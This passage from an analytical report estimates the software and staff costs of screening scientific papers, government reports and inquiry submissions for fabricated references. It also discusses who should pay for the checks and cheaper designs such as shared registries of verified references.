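Paper mills are also changing how they work and what they sell. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes mills that take public datasets, run them through standard analyses and have a model write the introduction and discussion. The data and references may be real, but the study has no scientific purpose. One publisher in STM's report saw a surge of papers built on the same kind of public dataset and began rejecting, before peer review, those that lacked proper validation. Eggleton suspects that chatbots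 have reduced demand for written papers, since customers can now produce their own, and that mills are selling citations instead.

For a while, the switch to chatbots could make existence checks more useful, because a mill that doesn't verify its model's output will publish fabricated references. But adding a reference checker would cost the mill very little. Avoiding the Hub's duplicate check would cost it more, because it would have to send each manuscript to one journal at a time, and a rejection could then delay a sale by months.

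## What screening costs and who should pay

Running a reference checker on a paper costs a few cents, but paying staff to examine its flags can cost from two dollars to more than sixty. Screening also delays documents and can harm authors whose references are real.

### Software and database access

The table gives running costs in US dollars. The last column assumes 1,000 papers with 40 references each, or 60 citations each for the claim check.

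| Check | Reported cost or time | For 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker, offline (Sakai and colleagues) | Free; 7–35 seconds per paper on a laptop | $0; 2–10 hours of computer time |
| RefChecker (Russinovich and colleagues) | About $0.04 per paper in one large scan | $40 |
| One language-model call per reference (Kim and colleagues) | $0.17–5.00 per 1,000 references | $7–200 |
| Language model with database lookups (Kim and colleagues) | $3.42–13.25 per 1,000 references | $137–530 |
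| Claim check (He and colleagues) | $0.011–0.012 per citation | $660–730 |

Kim and colleagues estimated most of their figures from list prices and an assumed length for each request. A commercial supplier such as GPTZero will presumably charge more than its running costs.

More expensive screening tools do not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the models with database lookups cost the most and wrongly flagged 43–48% of real references. The team's own free, rule-based program wrongly flagged 5%, although they developed it alongside the test. Small, free models flagged more than 95% of all references, whether real or fabricated.

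Free access to databases is also shrinking. Kim and colleagues report that Semantic Scholar has cut back its free service since 2024 and that OpenAlex began requiring an access key in early 2026. According to Russinovich, RefChecker takes one or two seconds per reference with a Semantic Scholar key and five to ten without one. At those rates, checking 40,000 references takes up to a day of computer time with a key and several days without one. Refused requests also take up staff time if the checker counts them as missing works.

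### Staff time for 1,000 papers

The number of staff hours depends on five inputs:

hours = *N* × [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *m* / 60

*N* is the number of references, *p* the share that are fabricated, *r* the checker's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *m* the minutes a person spends on each flag. For 1,000 papers, *N* is 40,000. If 0.27% of references are fabricated and the checker has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it produces 502 flags, which take about 42 hours to review at five minutes each. At the error rates Badalova and Mayr measured for the free tool Hallucinator, it would produce about 15,800 flags, which would take about 1,300 hours.

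Nobody seems to have timed this work, so five minutes is an assumption. A person can dismiss a garbled title in seconds but may need an hour to trace an old agency report. If staff cost $50 an hour, which is also an assumption, the low case costs about $2,100 and the high case about $66,000. Even the low case is about fifty times what Russinovich and colleagues paid to run their software.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are in the low case.

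| Input | Low case | Changed to | Staff hours (low case: 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 39% | 1,300 |
| Minutes per flag | 5 | 15 | 126 |
| Share of references fabricated | 0.27% | 2% | 96 |
| Recall | 95% | 50% | 38 |

The false-positive rate affects the cost of screening far more than any other factor. Halving recall makes screening look slightly cheaper because staff have fewer fabrications to confirm, so a buyer who compares only staff hours could choose a tool that misses half the fabricated references.

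At these rates, spending five minutes checking a flag costs $4.17. A tool that costs $13.25 per 1,000 references would therefore save a publisher money over a free one if it avoided four false alarms in every 1,000 references. The publisher can also change the rule for raising a flag at no cost. Kim and colleagues searched three databases for each reference. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 73% of real references. When they flagged only references missing from all three, that rate fell to 5%, but recall also fell, from 84% to 25%, because a title search doesn't catch a reference that combines a real title with wrong details. For 40,000 references, the second rule would cut the work from about 2,400 hours to 165. Adding a test for contradictory details can recover much of the lost recall.

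Real screening can take more effort than the low case assumes. Denny and colleagues examined 464 candidates to confirm 30 fabrications. At five minutes per candidate, that is 77 minutes per confirmed fabrication, compared with 24 in the low case. ICLR (2026) reports that area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing, looked at the flagged references first and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. If three people each spent five minutes on each of the 9,000 flags, the checking took 2,250 hours. Most of this work was probably unpaid and so would not appear in any budget.

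### Delay and harm to honest authors

The software delays a paper by minutes. Longer delays come from the queue for human review. If a publisher receives the 1,000 papers every month, it needs about a quarter of one full-time employee to review the flags in the low case and eight full-time employees in the high case. With only one full-time reviewer, it could clear about an eighth of the flags in the high case, and the backlog would grow every month.

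False alarms also affect many honest authors. If screening wrongly flags 1% of real references, a paper with 40 real references has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. An editor who wrote to every flagged author would then needlessly contact about a third of honest authors. If staff mistook one false flag in a hundred for a fabrication, about four in every thousand honest papers could face rejection. A wrongful rejection can delay an author by months if, as at ACL, the author has to resubmit.

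Kim and colleagues point out that every flag is an accusation against a named author, and some authors are flagged more than others. ICLR's system flagged references whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Language models that check references from memory also tend to flag recent work more often. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, so authors in fast-moving fields would face more questions.

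ICLR protected authors by having several people confirm each case and offering an appeal. Using three reviewers instead of one triples the staff cost, but a publisher can avoid much of the increase by having one person clear the obvious false alarms and adding the other two only before a rejection.

### A government report and an inquiry

The same formula gives very different results for other documents. The table assumes that three of the 100 references in a government report are fabricated. For the inquiry, it assumes 250 submissions with 20 references each, and that 0.5% of all those references are fabricated. Each flag still takes five minutes to check.

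| Document | References | Staff time, low error rates | Staff time, Hallucinator's rates | Checking every reference by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 papers | 40,000 | 42 hours | 1,300 hours | 3,300 hours |
| One government report | 100 | 20 minutes | 3.4 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Inquiry with 250 submissions | 5,000 | 6 hours | 165 hours | 420 hours |

The quality of the software hardly matters for a single report, because one official could look up every reference in about a day, at five minutes each and a cost of roughly $420. Reading the 15 most important sources to see whether they support the text would add five hours, at 20 minutes each. Some searches would take longer because government reports cite many laws and web pages, but even at 15 minutes per reference the lookups would take about three days. Any agency that commissions a national policy can afford this work.

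The error rate matters much more for an inquiry. A secretariat could clear the flags in a day at the low rates, but at Hallucinator's rates the work would occupy two people full time for the 17 days that Australia's climate inquiry had between its deadline and its first hearing. Few secretariats could spare two people. Checking only the claims that the committee's report repeats from submissions is easier to plan. If there are 60 sourced claims and each takes 20 minutes to trace and read, the job takes 20 hours whatever software the committee has.

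### The cost of not checking

Deloitte's fee for the Australian welfare report was about US$290,000. Checking a list of 300 references by hand would have cost around $1,250, or 0.4% of the fee. Refunding just 1% of the fee would have cost Deloitte more than twice as much as the check. South Africa's government lost its draft AI policy and the time that officials and the public had spent on it.

Litigation is harder to count, because real references would probably not have prevented the case over the US teen pregnancy grants. Corrections also take officials' time, and hurried corrections can add new mistakes, as happened with the US children's health assessment.

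Fake citations in scientific papers may do the most harm by wasting later readers' time. Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that every fake citation is a problem "that someone would have to deal with". That person is often unpaid. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience in Berlin, has identified more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research.

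In the low case, staff spend 24 minutes for each fabricated reference they find. Two later readers who each searched for the work for 15 minutes would waste more time than that, so the check soon saves time overall. With Hallucinator's error rates, staff spend 14 hours per find, and it would take 56 such readers to waste as much time. Most references in most papers probably never attract that many. A poor checker may therefore waste more time than it saves, unless the reference supports something important, such as a treatment.

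### Who could pay

| Payer | Who gains | Earliest chance to act | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Authors who avoid rejection, and all later readers | While writing | Checking takes time and may cost them a convenient claim |
| Publishers | Readers, and the publisher's own reputation | At submission | Many charge a fee for each paper they accept |
| Contractors | The client, and the contractor if it avoids a refund | Before delivering the draft | Admitting a fault may cost them part of the fee |
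| Agencies | The public and officials who use the report | On receiving the draft | A minister may be waiting for it |
| Parliaments | Members, and people whom a submission falsely accuses | On receiving a submission | Members may welcome evidence for their own side |
| A shared public service | Everyone, but small institutions most | When someone sends it a reference list | It depends on its funders and may hide its own errors |

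Authors can do the first check fastest because they should already have the works they cite. Hallucinator would wrongly flag about 16 references in a paper. An author with the articles on file could clear them in eight minutes, at half a minute each, but an editor would need 80 minutes. The Decoder reports that the CiteAudit website checks up to 500 citations a day for free. That is plenty for one author, but a publisher with 40,000 references would need 80 days.

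But careless authors, who most need to check their references, are the least likely to do it. Abbonato points out that reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote will store a fabricated reference beside real ones without warning. A check inside these programs, which authors already use, could warn them before the reference gets into a draft.

Publishers should therefore repeat the check and pay for it, but they can reduce the editor's work by requiring authors to supply a link or a copy for every reference that the submission system couldn't match. An editor might then need one minute per flag instead of five, so the low case would take about eight hours and the high case about 260. Authors would have to do some work, but much less than they saved the editor.

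Contractors are in the same position as authors and are already being paid, so the agency hiring them should require reference checks in the contract and expect the price to rise slightly. The agency should also pay for a second check of a sample. A parliament cannot reasonably charge the public for submitting evidence, so it should pay for its own checks, preferably by staff who serve every committee and don't answer to one chair.

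A shared service could spare organisations from each building the same tool. Publishers already share a plagiarism-checking service called Similarity Check, run by Crossref, a membership organisation that registers DOIs. It gives them access to the text-matching software iThenticate for an annual fee equal to 20% of their Crossref membership fee, plus a charge for each document. The journal editor Alison Johnston told Naddaf and Quill that she already uses iThenticate to spot unusual references, so plagiarism and reference checks could probably run together. In France, the national research agency CNRS gives its scientists a free reference checker called bibCheck, which Guillaume Cabanac helped to develop. Public money therefore pays for the earliest check, but only for CNRS staff.

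### Cheaper designs

**Requiring identifiers at submission.** A journal could refuse any reference without a DOI or similar code. Software could then compare each reference with the record for its identifier, which is faster and more reliable than searching by title. But many real works have no identifier. The *Lancet* audit left out 23% of references for this reason, which would be about nine in a list of 40. In Kim and colleagues' test, only 46% of the entries for real machine-learning papers had a DOI. A strict rule would push authors to drop books and agency reports they had used. It makes more sense to require an identifier where one exists and a link or copy for everything else. The software must still compare titles.

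Checking one paper in ten, chosen at random, would cut the low case from 42 hours to about four. But it would leave nine tenths of the fabricated references in place, so random checks are worthwhile only if the risk of an audit makes authors more careful, which nobody has shown.

Checking a random sample of a document's references is more useful when a large share of them are fabricated. An official can check 20 references in an hour and 40 minutes. In South Africa's draft policy, where at least six of 67 sources were fabricated, a sample of that size would have had an 89% chance of including at least one. In the US children's health assessment, with seven in 522, the chance would have been only 24%. An agency should check every reference in a long, controversial report.

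**Editors could limit claim checks to the references a conclusion depends on**, as He and colleagues recommend. Most of the cost of running their software comes from reading the full text of each cited article, but staff time would again be the larger expense. Checking every reference would leave an editor about a dozen unnecessary flags to dismiss per paper, at the rate Mocan and colleagues' tool produced them. At ten minutes per flag, that is 2,000 hours for 1,000 papers. Checking only five key citations per paper would produce about one unnecessary flag per paper and reduce the total to 167 hours.

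This design suits claim checks much better than existence checks, because software can search for every reference on the list at almost no extra cost. Someone other than the author should choose the citations, because an author who doubts a source has a reason not to choose it.

Journals should keep one shared record of verified references. At present, one journal may spend ten minutes establishing that an obscure report exists, and another may repeat the search a week later. With a shared record, the second journal could skip the search. If half of all false flags concern works that somebody has already confirmed, the low case would fall from 42 hours to 25, and the high case from 1,300 to about 660.

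A shared record would also reduce disputes. The tool from Neralla and colleagues can change its verdict between runs, so a paper might pass when its author checks it and fail when the journal does. Sakai and colleagues let authors, reviewers and organisers use the same fixed version of a database, which should give them all the same result. They also propose that authors submit documents to justify wrongly flagged references. Those documents could go into the shared record.

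If an editor confirmed an invented article by mistake, everyone's later checks would pass it. Each entry should therefore include a date, the name of the institution that confirmed it and a link to the work, and anyone should be able to challenge it. Even with this risk, this is the most promising of the four designs because it reduces the false-positive rate, which determines most of the cost.

### Small journals and poorer countries

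A journal that publishes 50 papers a year has about 2,000 references to check. HalluCiteChecker could process them in half an hour on a cheap laptop if its databases cover the journal's field. The editor would spend two hours a year reviewing flagged references at the low error rates and 66 hours at Hallucinator's rates, which is a lot for a volunteer.

Journals in poorer countries are more likely to face the higher figure because they often cite local work that the large databases don't cover. Some of the publications that Naddaf and Quill could not resolve by hand cited regional journals in languages other than English. If a well-funded news team with time to search could not verify these references, a small journal will have trouble too. Better records of local work would help with this problem, which free software does not address.

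From January 2027, Crossref will lower most of its registration fees for all 25,000 members and stop charging for records of older works (Ofiesh, 2026). A small publisher could then register its back issues without paying for each article, and checkers would wrongly flag fewer references to them. Publishers would still have to prepare the records, so those with no staff to do it would gain little.

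Crossref membership has become cheaper for the smallest publishers. Since January 2026, Crossref has charged $200 a year to organisations with annual publishing revenue or expenses of up to $1,000. At 20% of that, the annual fee for Similarity Check would be $40 before any charge per document, which is at least 4% of such a publisher's budget. Crossref also charges Similarity Check fees to members of its GEM programme, which waives other fees for organisations in the poorest countries. Bank charges add to the expense, because Crossref no longer writes off the shortfall when, for example, a member sends $275 and only $255 arrives.

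A shared reference check that copied this pricing would leave out the journals that need it most. Large publishers could instead pay by volume and cover free use for small ones. They would benefit too, because each time an editor in Nairobi or La Paz confirmed that a local article exists, the large publishers' staff would have one fewer false alarm to check.
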